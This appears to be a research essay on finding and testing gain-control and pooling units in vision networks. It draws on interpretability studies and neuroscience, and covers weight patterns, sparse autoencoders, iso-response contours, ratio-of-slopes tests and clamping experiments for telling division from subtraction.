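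Even here, subtraction can look like a change of gain. With h set to 1 for every unit, a least-squares fit to 5, 1 and 0 gives an offset of −2 and a gain of 0.86, because the ReLU set the third response to zero. A unit that responds to the background without changing the gain will also predict the gain if another unit is changing it.

### Patterns in the weights

A unit can influence others only through its outgoing weights, which are available without showing the network any images. A gain candidate should suppress many targets, so its outgoing weights should have the same sign and similar sizes. Two numbers capture this for a unit with outgoing weights w to N targets:

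one-sidedness = |Σ w| / Σ |w|

spread = (Σ |w|)² / (N · Σ w²)

One-sidedness and spread both equal 1 when all the weights are identical. For example, a broad unit whose eight outgoing weights alternate between −0.3 and −0.2 has a one-sidedness of 1 and a spread of 0.96. An ordinary detector with weights of 0.9, −0.4, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3, 0 and 0 has a one-sidedness of 0.20 and a spread of 0.45.

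Raw weights can be misleading, though. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change what the network does. This rescaling leaves both numbers for that unit unchanged, but rescaling its targets in the same way changes the spread. Dividing each weight by the typical variation in the target's input removes this effect. Batch normalisation should be merged into the convolutions first, because its learned scale can be negative, which reverses the sign of every weight into that channel.

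A unit with nearly constant activity can have the same weight pattern and serve only as a bias. A sky detector might suppress every unit for indoor objects. The activity measures would exclude both, the first because it doesn't follow contrast and the second because it responds to few patterns. A gain unit could also have only positive outgoing weights, if it excites other units that do the suppressing, so a search limited to one layer of connections would miss it.

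A pooling unit should have similar positive incoming weights from filters that are shifted or sign-reversed copies of one another. For example, a filter with weights (1, 0, −1, 0) across the stripes has a sign-reversed copy, (−1, 0, 1, 0), and a copy shifted by a quarter of a cycle, (0, 1, 0, −1). Similarity is usually measured by the cosine between two lists of weights. Compared with the original filter, the reversed copy has a cosine of −1 and the shifted copy has a cosine of 0, so a search for similar filters would miss both. The comparison has to try every shift and sign reversal and keep the highest cosine, which here is 1.

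The signs of the incoming weights strongly affect what the unit computes. If z is the filter's output before rectification, equal positive weights on the filter and its reversed copy give ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, which is the same for light-on-dark and dark-on-light edges. Opposite weights give ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which undoes the rectification. Adding copies of the filter shifted across its stripes can make the unit tolerant of movement, while adding copies shifted along the stripes makes it a detector for longer edges.

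Deeper filters act on other channels instead of pixels, so their weights are hard to compare directly. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated a related search in InceptionV1. The method shows the network each image in 16 rotations and their mirror images, and learns features that describe the activity in all 32 versions together. It compares two features by their highest cosine similarity across all the rotations and reflections. This sorted the features into families such as curves and lines without anyone naming them first. It also showed that a line feature returns to itself after half a turn, while a curve feature needs a full turn. Replacing the rotations with small shifts and contrast reversals would adapt the method to pooling.

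### Units that use a built-in divider

In a transformer, a unit can change the gain of others without any negative weights. Suppose a token has three channels with values of 3, 4 and 0. RMS normalisation turns the first two into 1.04 and 1.39. If a unit writes 12 into the third channel, the first two become 0.40 and 0.53 instead. Their ratio stays the same, but both shrink by more than half. A unit that writes large values into a channel that later layers mostly ignore is therefore a candidate gain-control unit.

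Language models contain such units. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron that, when made more active, greatly increases the divisor in layer normalisation and makes the model less certain about the next word, while hardly changing the order of its guesses. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) finds these neurons from weights alone, by looking for large outgoing weights with little direct effect on which word the model predicts. Large outgoing weights do not identify them in every model, since *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that the corresponding neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller outgoing weights than other neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling these neurons in versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation changed the model's error very little, so most of their effect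 had come through layer normalisation.

Current video generators provide a similar case. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, recorded the activity of four such models and found that each typically had one dominant channel with very large values. The values were highest in the first frame and at the edges of later ones. When they set this channel to zero at those positions in Wan2.1-1.3B, the attention and feed-forward layers added 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as normal to the tokens there. When they raised the channel to 2.5 times its maximum, the layers added about half as much as normal. This is good evidence that training can produce a gain signal in a vision model. But the model's built-in normalisation does the dividing, and the signal depends mainly on position in the video, whereas cortical gain control follows contrast.

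Softmax attention provides a second way to find candidates. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) likens a token that attracts a great deal of attention, and so reduces the influence of the other tokens, to a huge channel that shrinks the other channels. Vision transformers have such tokens, which have unusually large values and often lie in plain background. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that they make up about 2% of image patches in DINOv2, a model trained without labels.

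Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found the neurons that create unusually large tokens. They marked every patch whose token exceeded a set length, averaged each earlier neuron's activity over those patches, and ranked the neurons by that average. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons stood out. Copying their activity to another patch moved the large token there, while doing the same with random neurons had little effect. Jiang and colleagues note that most research on vision neurons looks for links to image features and neglects other functions. Their ranking requires only a measurable event inside the network, not an image feature, and that event could also be a drop in the gain of a whole layer. However, they did not show that these neurons control gain, and the large tokens also hold information about the image as a whole.

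### When no single unit does the job

Without the broad unit, the summed activity of the toy layer's four remaining units still equals the contrast in every image, although each unit alone correlates with contrast at only 0.28. If the next layer also has one unit per orientation, with a weight of 0.7 from its own orientation and −0.3 from each of the other three, then each unit in that layer takes 1.0 times its own orientation's activity and subtracts 0.3 times the total, even though no single unit computes the total. The weight measures don't detect this, because each source unit has one positive and three negative weights, which gives it a one-sidedness of only 0.125.

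The total lies along a direction, meaning a fixed set of weights over the units of a layer. There are still reasons to start with single units. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that this encourages, but doesn't guarantee, features that line up with units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), single units of AlexNet matched most visual concepts better than random combinations of units did. But *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports directions that detect curves at orientations for which the network has no dedicated unit.

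Gain signals may be especially likely to be spread across several units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) presents the hypothesis that the units that align with meaningful features are those that are active while others are silent. A gain signal, by contrast, is most active when many other units are active.

Regression can find candidate directions by choosing the weights that best predict the fitted gain g on half the images, then testing them on the other half. Accurate predictions on the second half are weak evidence, because almost any layer, trained or not, has a weighted sum that follows contrast. We also need to check whether the next layer uses that sum. Multiplying the next layer's weights by the direction gives the direction's outgoing weights. In the toy example, with a weight of 1 on each source unit, each target receives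 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. One-sidedness and spread are both 1, so the direction passes the test that every individual unit failed.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a layer's activity without needing a variable to predict. It is a small network trained to reconstruct that activity from a long list of directions, called latents, of which only a few may be active at once. This restriction suits curves and wheels better than gain, which should be active on most images. In language models, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that latents that are active very often tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so that two latents cover one line. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that when latents can't be negative, the autoencoder has to split the variable along that line into a positive and a negative half. A search for gain signals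 should therefore rejoin the pairs before computing any correlations and not discard latents for being active too often.

Finding pooling stages requires looking for groups of directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaced single latents with blocks of several directions that switch on together. On artificial data with known structure, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each component's variance, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. In trained vision models, the concepts typically occupied two to four dimensions, and the curve detectors of InceptionV1 drew on one continuous family of curves.

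The length of a block's activity indicates that a feature is present, and the position within the block indicates which version it is. If the two directions of a block carry c·cos φ and c·sin φ, its length is c, which is the square root of the energy model's output. Fel and colleagues' method calculates that length, but the network itself may never calculate it. Such a block shows that the inputs for pooling are available, so the next step is to look for a later unit that combines them.

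### Inhibition behind the ReLU

Searching for the images that inhibit a unit most works badly, because the ReLU turns both −1 and −10 into zero. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that inhibition matters mainly when something is also exciting the unit. A unit with an excitation of 6 and an inhibition of 5.5 gives the same output as one with an excitation of 0.5 and no inhibition, but removing inhibition would change only the first unit's output.

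For each input to a unit, the method multiplies the input's activity by the gradient, which is how much the unit's response changes per small change in that input. It then adds up the positive and negative products separately. An image is called maximally tense when both sums are large in magnitude.

They applied this to a curve detector in InceptionV1. In some tense images, the exciting and inhibiting curves were in different places, as in surround suppression. In others, different channels excited and inhibited the unit at the same position, as a mask does in cross-orientation suppression. They also mapped the 10,000 of 100,000 images with the largest products. In the map for another unit in the same layer, coarse patterns held the response to a moderate level when they appeared with something that excited the unit. Either gain control or plain subtraction would produce this effect.

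Hamblin and colleagues identified a serious source of false positives. Networks can store more features than they have units, which is called superposition, and this makes unrelated features interfere. In small networks they trained to compute the absolute values of six inputs, twelve hidden units were enough to avoid interference. With fewer units, an input both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. They reasoned that interference should make the same images tense for many units at once, and they often found this pattern in the deeper layers of InceptionV1.

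A shared normalisation pool would also produce this overlap, because a busy image would suppress many units together. The source of the inhibition should help to distinguish a shared pool from interference. With a shared pool, the negative products for different units should come from the same inputs, or from the same direction, and should follow the pool's activity. There is no reason to expect interference to follow overall activity so closely.

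*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) proposes a third possibility. About half the weights in a typical network are negative, and the paper suggests that these give each feature an "inhibitory feature surround", a set of similar features that the unit must not respond to, wherever they appear in the image. A banana detector, for example, must not respond to a duck's bill. The paper tests this idea by disabling inhibitory connections. This kind of inhibition should differ from unit to unit, whereas a normalisation pool sends the same signal to many units. The number of units that share an inhibitory input is therefore a better clue to gain control than the strength of the inhibition.

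### Contributions instead of activity

A unit's activity shows what drives it but not how it affects the network's output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured each unit's contribution to the output, which depends on both its activity and the effect of that activity. The quickest estimate is activity multiplied by the gradient, but these products need not add up to the output when the network divides one signal by another. For example, if r = v / (1 + p), with v = 8 and p = 3, the response is 2, but the products are +2 for v and −1.5 for p, which add up to 0.5. Melander and colleagues mainly used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a series of inputs leading up to the actual image, so that the contributions add up to the output.

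Melander and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50 with 50,000 photographs, taking the score of the winning class as the output. A very active unit could lower that score. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this relationship weakened in later layers. They suggest that early channels may be removing redundancy between neighbouring parts of the image, as cells in the retina do. That would make the early layers a reasonable place to start, but edge detectors that raise the score in one part of an image and lower it in another could produce the same result.

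A sparse autoencoder then grouped channels that contributed together, without using class labels. The groups followed particular classes more closely than single channels did. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels identified from the two best-matching groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes. The method also worked on a vision transformer, though removing channels was less effective there.

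As it stands, this grouping would probably miss gain control. It uses only positive contributions, which excludes suppression, and a unit that scales everything isn't tied to any particular class. Both choices are easy to change. One could keep the negative contributions, use the response of each of many hidden units as the output in turn, and look for a group of channels that lowers nearly all of these responses.

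### Are uninterpretable units a good place to look?

One place to look for candidates is among the units that nobody can name. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) made it possible to list these automatically by scoring each unit for interpretability. In each round, an image-similarity model is given nine images that strongly excite the unit, nine that excite it least, and two new images, one of each sort. The model then matches each new image to one of the sets. The score is the model's average estimated probability of being right over 20 rounds, so 0.5 is chance. It correlates at 0.80 with scores from human participants, close to the maximum that the noise in the human data allows.

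Researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and some models had a separate group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5. These low-scoring units may not be the ones that perform gain control. A unit that sums contrast would probably score high, because busy textures are easy to tell apart from clear sky and blank walls. A pooling unit should also score about as well as the units that feed it. A low score may mean only that a unit responds to several unrelated things.

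The score also averages each convolutional channel over the whole image, which hides where the channel was active, and it leaves out units whose output never changes. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour, so a high score is not evidence of training. Researchers who examine only high-scoring units may well discard the best candidates, so the screen should include low-scoring units too.

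## How can division be told apart from subtraction?

A unit that lowers the responses of many others may be dividing them or subtracting from them, and the results can look much alike. Suppose a unit receives a drive x, subtracts another unit's activity y and raises the result to the power 3.4. Raising y from 0 to 1 reduces the unit's responses to drives of 4, 5 and 6 to 38%, 47% and 54% of their original values. With a little noise, it would look as if y roughly halves the gain.

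*Multiplicative Gain Changes Are Induced by Excitation or Inhibition Alone* (Murphy and Miller, 2003) raised this problem for cortical neurons. In earlier theories, neither excitation nor inhibition alone could multiply the curve relating a cell's firing to its input current. But physiologists plot firing against a property of the stimulus, and on that plot addition or subtraction can look like a change of gain.

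Subtraction can also look like division when inhibition grows with the drive. If the inhibition y is always half the drive x, then x − y is half of x, the same result as halving the gain. *Computing the effects of excitatory-inhibitory balance on neuronal input-output properties*, a modelling paper from 2026, reports that for brief stimuli, inhibition of fixed strength shifted a neuron's response curve up or down, and only inhibition that grew with excitation rescaled it. An experimenter therefore has to vary x and y separately.

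In a network without dividing layers, x and y should be the contrasts of two patterns in the image or the activity of units several layers upstream. A test on a unit's immediate inputs will always find subtraction, because the unit only rectifies their weighted sum, so division can only appear across several layers.

### A ratio of slopes

Brozović, Abbott and Andersen (2008), in *Mechanism of gain modulation at single neuron and network levels*, derived a test that does not require knowing how the inputs depend on the stimulus. They compared two rules for a response R:

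product: R = f(x) · g(y)

sum through a curve: R = F(f(x) + g(y))

Here f, g and F can be any smooth functions. Division is a product, since g(y) can be 1/(s + y), and subtraction is a sum in which g is negative. The test uses the ratio

G = (∂R/∂x · ∂R/∂y) / (∂²R/∂x∂y)

The numerator is the effect of a small change in x times the effect of a small change in y. The denominator, the mixed derivative, is how much the effect of x changes as y changes, and it is zero for plain addition.

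For a product, the two slopes are f′g and fg′ and the mixed derivative is f′g′, so

G = (f′g · fg′) / (f′g′) = fg = R

For a sum through a curve, the slopes are F′f′ and F′g′ and the mixed derivative is F″f′g′. The unknown f′ and g′ cancel again, leaving G = (F′)²/F″. If the curve raises the sum to the power p, this becomes

G = p · R / (p − 1)

Plotting G against R then gives a line steeper than the diagonal. Its slope is 2 for squaring, 1.42 for a power of 3.4 and 1.11 for a power of 10, so subtraction is harder to tell from multiplication when the curve is steeper. With an exponential curve, G equals R and no test can tell them apart, because subtracting y before the exponential is the same as dividing by e^y after it.

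Brozović and colleagues simulated noisy neurons at every combination of nine values of x and five of y to see how much data the test needs. When x had a bell-shaped effect, about 15 repeats of each combination were enough to detect a sum raised to the power 3.4. When the effect was S-shaped, they needed about 100 repeats, or about 4,500 presentations for one cell. A vision network needs only one presentation of each combination because it lacks this noise.

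They also applied the test to two small trained networks that converted a sound's position relative to the head into its position relative to the eyes. One network used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve given by R = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the summed input. In the other, the slope of each unit's curve depended on the variance of its inputs, which allowed something close to multiplication. In both networks, the example units matched G = R only at low responses.

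The sigmoid result follows from the formula, which gives G = R(1 − R)/(1 − 2R). The unit seems to multiply at a response of 0.01, where G is 0.0101, but clearly doesn't at 0.3, where G is 0.525. In the other network, holding the variances fixed during the task changed little, so the trained network hardly used the multiplication available to it. A design that permits gain control is therefore poor evidence that the trained network uses it.

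### A true normaliser can fail

Brozović and colleagues count normalisation among the multiplicative mechanisms. That is correct for R = x/(s + y), but a normalisation pool usually includes the unit itself:

R = x / (s + x + y)

Now x appears in the numerator and the divisor, and the response is no longer a function of x times a function of y. Working through the derivatives gives

G = R · (s + y) / (s + y − x)

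With s and y both at 0.2, the test gives these values:

| Drive x | Response R | G | G divided by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.71 | 4.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1.00 |

At a drive of 0.4, the mixed derivative is zero and G is undefined, so the plain test rejects division even though the unit only divides. At a drive of 0.2, the unit gives the same ratio as one that squares a sum.

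This normaliser can also be written as a sum passed through a curve. Substituting u = log x − log(s + y) into the sigmoid gives x/(s + x + y), and this formula produces the values in the table. If f and g can be any functions, including logarithms, some responses fit both "division" and "subtraction followed by a curve". The experimenter can therefore tell the two apart only after fixing the scale on which x and y are measured, such as contrast or the activity of named units.

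One repair is to transform the response. If γ is the largest response the unit can give, then

R / (γ − R) = x / (s + y)

which is a product again. It needs a good estimate of γ, which a unit may never approach at realistic contrasts. A sigmoid applied to any sum also turns into a product under this transformation, so the transformed response must in addition rise in proportion to x.

A better fix, where it works, is to change the unit's drive without changing the pool. Rotating a grating at fixed contrast does this if the pool weights all orientations equally. The response is then the product of two factors, one for orientation and one for the contrasts of the grating and mask, and G should equal R. This is why, in the first worked example, the response to the less favoured grating stayed at a quarter of the response to the preferred one. G and R would match only approximately if the pool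 favoured similar orientations, like those Burg and colleagues fitted to monkey V1.

### Derivatives that vanish

ReLU networks pose a more basic difficulty. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) points out that all their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, because the response consists of straight pieces. Computing G then involves dividing by zero at nearly every image. These zeros are not evidence against division, since a network that imitated the normalisation equation with thousands of tiny straight pieces would have them too. The problem mostly doesn't arise in vision transformers and ConvNeXt, which normally use a smooth curve called GELU and also contain layer normalisation.

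To study interactions between pixels, *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces every ReLU in a trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth version of it, without retraining. Torop and colleagues object that smoothing every internal unit gives only coarse control over the result. They trained a small network to memorise a function whose mixed derivatives in four quadrants were 5, 3, 12 and −10, then estimated the mixed derivative at the point where the quadrants meet. The SoftPlus estimate matched the average of 2.5 only over a narrow range of smoothing.

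Their own method smooths the network's output instead. It adds random noise δ of variance σ² to the input, computes the gradient there, multiplies it by δ/σ² and averages over many samples. The estimate stayed near 2.5 except at the smallest amounts of smoothing, and the method also works for units inside a network. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) also found SoftPlus noisy, and used a different smooth replacement for ReLU to find interacting groups of pixels in VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet classifiers.

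A non-zero mixed derivative after smoothing doesn't indicate division, though. If a ReLU unit subtracts y from x and its response is smoothed with Gaussian noise, G is π/2 (about 1.57) times R at the threshold, but only 1.25 times R one standard deviation below it. Smoothing gives subtraction an accelerating response curve, which makes it somewhat resemble division, especially where responses are weak.

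### Tables instead of derivatives

It is simpler to take finite steps. Measure the response at two values of x and two of y. Call the starting response a, the response after a step in x b, the response after a step in y c, and the response after both d. The finite version of the ratio is

G = (b − a)(c − a) / (d − b − c + a)

Multiplying out shows that G equals a exactly when a · d = b · c. A true product meets this condition however large the steps are. On a bigger grid, the condition means that every row of the table is a multiple of every other row, so the table is a matrix of rank one.

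Consider a divider, 0.2x/(0.2 + y), and a subtractor, x − 0.5y. They agree when y is zero:

| Rule and value of y | x = 0.2 | x = 0.4 | x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, y = 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Division, y = 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Division, y = 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Subtraction, y = 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Subtraction, y = 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

For the divider, 0.20 × 0.20 equals 0.40 × 0.10. For the subtractor, 0.20 × 0.30 is 0.06 and 0.40 × 0.10 is 0.04.

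How well a single product fits the whole table is a poor test, because a subtractor can also fit well. The best rank-one approximation to the subtractor's nine values accounts for 99% of their summed squares. In recordings from neurons, noise could easily hide the remaining 1%, but a network has no such noise, so the 1% is a real departure from multiplication. The departure is also systematic, since the fraction of the subtractor's response that survives the mask rises steadily with x.

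Brozović and colleagues preferred G to a rank test because a multiplicative rule may hold over only part of a unit's range, while rank describes the whole table. Testing small blocks of four responses avoids this problem. The steps must still be large enough to cross several points where units switch on or off, or every block will look like pure addition. Blocks in which the ReLU has set responses to zero should also be excluded, since two zeros can satisfy a · d = b · c whatever the rule.

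### Lines of equal response

Another approach is to look for different stimuli that give the same response. Plotted as x against y, these stimuli form an iso-response curve, like a height contour on a map. Gollisch and Herz (2012) explain in *The iso-response method* why this helps when a cell combines its inputs and then passes the result through a rising output curve. The output curve changes the response equally everywhere along a contour, so the contour's shape depends only on how the cell combined the inputs.

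This solves the problem of units that belong to their own pools. The response x/(s + x + y) always rises with x/(s + y), so the two rules have the same contours. If s is 0.2, the response is 0.5 when x = 0.2 + y and 0.25 when x = (0.2 + y)/3.

| Rule | Contours |
|---|---|
| Subtraction: x − ky | Parallel straight lines |
| Division: x / (s + x + y) | Straight lines fanning out from one point |
| Division with squares: x² / (σ² + x² + y²) | Hyperbolas, bending away from zero |
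| Sum of squares: x² + y² | Circles around zero |
| Maximum: max(x, y) | Two straight edges meeting at a right angle |

Telling division from subtraction takes contours at two or more response levels, because both give a straight line at any single level. (Subtracting squares, as in x² − ky², also gives hyperbolas.) The experimenter adds a mask and measures how much more drive is needed to restore the original response. With a mask of 0.2, the divider above needs twice the drive at every level, such as 0.13 instead of 0.07, or 0.4 instead of 0.2. The subtractor x − 0.5y needs 0.1 more at every level. I expect this to be the most useful of the tests for networks, because it requires neither derivatives nor a known output curve.

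*Closed-Loop Measurements of Iso-Response Stimuli Reveal Dynamic Nonlinear Stimulus Integration in the Retina* (Bölinger and Gollisch, 2012) used contours to study salamander ganglion cells, the output cells of the retina. The researchers split the centre of each cell's receptive field into two halves and gave each half its own contrast. A computer counted the spikes as they came in and adjusted the contrasts until the cell gave a chosen response, such as six spikes.

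These cells respond mainly to darkening. Many had roughly circular contours where both halves darkened, as a sum of squares predicts. Where one half brightened, the contour ran parallel to that half's axis, which shows that the brightening had almost no effect. In 20 of 45 cells, however, the contour had a notch along the diagonal. These cells needed surprisingly little contrast when both halves darkened equally, but a great deal when only one did.

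Bölinger and Gollisch attribute the notch to a local gain control, in which strong stimulation of one area triggers inhibition. Two results support the role of inhibition. Contours based on the time of the first spike had no notch, as expected if the inhibition arrives slightly late. When they blocked inhibition with drugs in four of the notched cells, the notch disappeared in all four.

Subtraction can also produce a notch, so a notch alone does not show that this inhibition is divisive. Suppose each half contributes its squared contrast minus 80% of the amount by which that square exceeds 0.5, in arbitrary units. The total then reaches 1 at a contrast of 1.73 in one half alone, or 0.71 in both together. A cell that simply added contrasts and also needed 1.73 in one half would need 0.87 in both. A ReLU is enough to subtract the excess in this way.

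### Curvature and what it leaves open

The direction in which a contour bends does help to separate pooling from suppression. Golden, Vilankar and colleagues (2016), in *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons*, link curvature towards the origin (uniform grey) to invariance, and curvature away from it to several effects that a linear receptive field cannot explain. *Understanding neurons using response geometry* illustrates inward curvature with a phase-invariant cell. One axis is the cell's preferred pattern and the other is the same pattern with its stripes shifted. Moving along the curved contour slides the stripes sideways while the response stays constant. Moving along a straight contour only changes the proportions in which the two patterns are overlaid.

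Contours measured in cortex include both kinds. In *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005) found elliptical contours for pairs of filters in V1 cells, consistent with a weighted sum of squares. Gollisch and Herz describe a study of colour in monkey V1 in which the surfaces of equal response were flat, ellipsoidal or hyperboloidal, depending on the cell. They suggest that active suppression produces the hyperboloids.

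Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, worked out the shape of contours of equal response in artificial networks. In a single layer where each unit applies a nonlinear function to its own weighted sum, every contour is straight and at right angles to the unit's weights. If a unit's output also depends on other units in its layer, as in divisive normalisation, the contours are generally curved.

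They measured this in networks trained on natural images, whose units inhibit one another in proportion to the overlap between their weights. For each network size, they tested 100 units and 600 planes per unit, which required 54 million image presentations. The contours bent outwards in nearly all the planes relevant to the training images, and more strongly in networks with more units. The inhibition in these networks is subtractive, so outward curvature is a sign of competition between units but can't be used to tell division from subtraction. Curvature also doesn't require connections within a layer, since an ordinary two-layer network can compute x − ReLU(y − 0.2), whose contours bend at y = 0.2.

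### Level sets in a trained ResNet

A plane shows only a small part of what a unit responds to. The full set of images that produce the same response is called a level set. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, studied these sets in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. They used an image generator controlled by 4,096 numbers. For each of 360 units in six layers, they found an image that excited the unit strongly, then searched for images that gave chosen fractions of that response and were as similar to that first image, or as different from it, as possible. They ran 792,000 searches in total, some starting from the first image and others from random ones.

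Among images that produced the same response in middle layers, the one most different from the original was much further from it than the most similar one. The response of these units therefore drops much faster in some directions than in others. Near the output, the ratio of the two distances fell to about 1.8, so the response dropped at a similar rate in every direction. Searches from random images also found matches much further away than searches from the original did, which suggests that a unit has several separate peaks. In two middle blocks this difference was smaller, with ratios of 1.53 and 1.62, as if ridges connected the peaks.

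Wang and Ponce also compared two-dimensional response maps from the network with maps from monkey V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition. In both, the level at which a contour stopped being a single loop around the peak fell from early to late stages, with correlations of −0.57 in cortex and −0.59 in the network.

Pooling would produce the flat directions found in middle-layer units, but so would ignoring part of the image. Many of the changes that left a response constant had no simple name like "rotation" or "change of colour", so a search restricted to nameable changes would miss much of a unit's invariance. The maps are less useful for studying gain control, which should act on contrast, because Wang and Ponce kept the length of the generator's code fixed to avoid changes that are mostly changes in contrast. A map with the contrast of a preferred pattern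 on one axis and the contrast of a mask on the other would be a better test of gain control.

### Fitting rival models

Gratings and masks test a few combinations very precisely. To find out whether a rule also holds for photographs, one can fit competing models to a unit's responses and compare their predictions for images left out of the fit. Let x be the unit's drive and p a weighted sum of the activity in a proposed pool:

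subtractive: R = F(x − k·p)

divisive: R = F(x / (1 + m·p))

general: R = F((x − k·p) / (1 + m·p))

Here k and m set the strength of the suppression, and F is a rising curve fitted separately for each model. The subtractive and divisive models have the same number of adjustable values. Every model needs a flexible F, because otherwise the divisive model could fit better just by levelling off at high contrast. With a flexible F, it also doesn't matter whether the unit is counted in its own pool, since F absorbs the difference. The general model contains the other two as special cases. If it predicts responses to new images no better than the divisive model, and both predict them better than the subtractive one, the evidence favours division. If it predicts them better than both, the unit probably combines subtraction and division, or does something else.

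Ordinary held-out photographs may not distinguish the models. Drive and pool activity both rise with contrast, so most photographs cover only a narrow band of combinations of the two. For example, the rules x/(1 + 5p) and 0.833(x − p) both give 0.33 and 0.25 when x is 0.5 and p is 0.1 or 0.2. They differ when x is 1 and p is 0.2, where division gives 0.50 and subtraction gives 0.67. It is better to hold out whole regions, such as strong drive with weak pool activity, or to search a large collection for the images on which the fitted models disagree most.

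A model's structure can also determine whether inhibition looks like division or subtraction. *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity* reports gain control in small networks fitted to neurons in auditory cortex. For an example neuron, raising the activity of an inhibitory hidden unit lowered the slope of the response to an excitatory one, which is closer to division than to subtraction. This effect disappeared when the same inhibition was instead applied to the excitatory hidden unit. A comparison should therefore test models in which the pool's signal enters at different points.

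Finally, the fitting procedure needs to be tested on data with a known answer. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* describes changes in a neuron's responses with a power law that is a pure change of gain at one setting and approximately an addition at others. As a control, the study simulated neurons with only gain changes and analyzed them in the same way as the recordings. The equivalent test for a vision network is to build one artificial unit that divides and one that subtracts, drive both with the network's real activity, and check that the comparison picks the right model for each.

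## What does removing or clamping a unit show, and when does it mislead?

All the tests so far change only the image. A claim about a stage also needs an experiment that changes particular units in the network. Ablation removes a unit's influence by setting its output to zero, to its average or to a value from another image. Clamping holds the output at a chosen value while the image varies.

Neuroscientists do something similar in living cortex with optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that an experimenter can drive or silence them. Atallah, Bruns and colleagues (2012), in *Parvalbumin-Expressing Interneurons Linearly Transform Cortical Responses to Visual Stimuli*, worked on a large class of inhibitory cells in the visual cortex of mice, which contain the protein parvalbumin. Raising or lowering these cells' activity strongly changed the firing of pyramidal cells,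 the main excitatory cells, but only modestly changed their tuning. One equation described the effect:

R′ = max(0, a·R + b)

R is a cell's original response to a stimulus, and R′ is its response to the same stimulus during the manipulation. The factor a changes the gain, and b shifts every response by the same amount. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises the changes as largely divisive and partly additive.

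### Slopes and intercepts

The same analysis works in a network. One can clamp a candidate unit, show many images, and plot each target unit's new response against its original one. The slope of the line is a and the intercept is b. If removing the candidate changes a target's responses from 10, 20 and 30 to 15, 30 and 45, the slope is 1.5 and the intercept is 0, so the candidate seems to have been dividing the responses by 1.5. If they become 15, 25 and 35 instead, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 5, which indicates that the candidate was subtracting 5.

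Comparing the new responses with the original ones brings back the problem that subtraction can look like division when inhibition grows with the drive. Suppose a target unit receives drives of 20, 40 and 60, and the candidate unit always subtracts half the drive, leaving responses of 10, 20 and 30. Setting the candidate to zero restores the responses to 20, 40 and 60. Plotted against the original responses, these give a line with a slope of 2 and no intercept, as removing a divisive unit could, although nothing in the network divides.

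Comparing two clamped values avoids this error. With the candidate held at 5, the responses are 15, 35 and 55. At 10, they are 10, 30 and 50. Plotting the second set against the first gives a slope of 1 and a shift of −5, as expected for subtraction. Using several clamped values is better still. A unit that divides by 1 plus its activity should give slopes of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 at values of 1, 2 and 3, measured against a clamp at zero. A subtractive unit should shift the responses by equal steps at those values.

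The number of images also matters, because a line fits any two points. *Feedforward Inhibition Allows Input Summation to Vary in Recurrent Cortical Networks* reports that driving parvalbumin cells in awake mice lowered other cells' baseline firing from 5.4 to 2.4 spikes per second, and their extra response to a high-contrast stimulus from 7.6 to 5.3. Plotting firing with the parvalbumin cells driven against firing without gives a line with a slope of 0.70 and an intercept of −1.4, a mixture of division and subtraction. But these two points can't show whether the relationship is linear.

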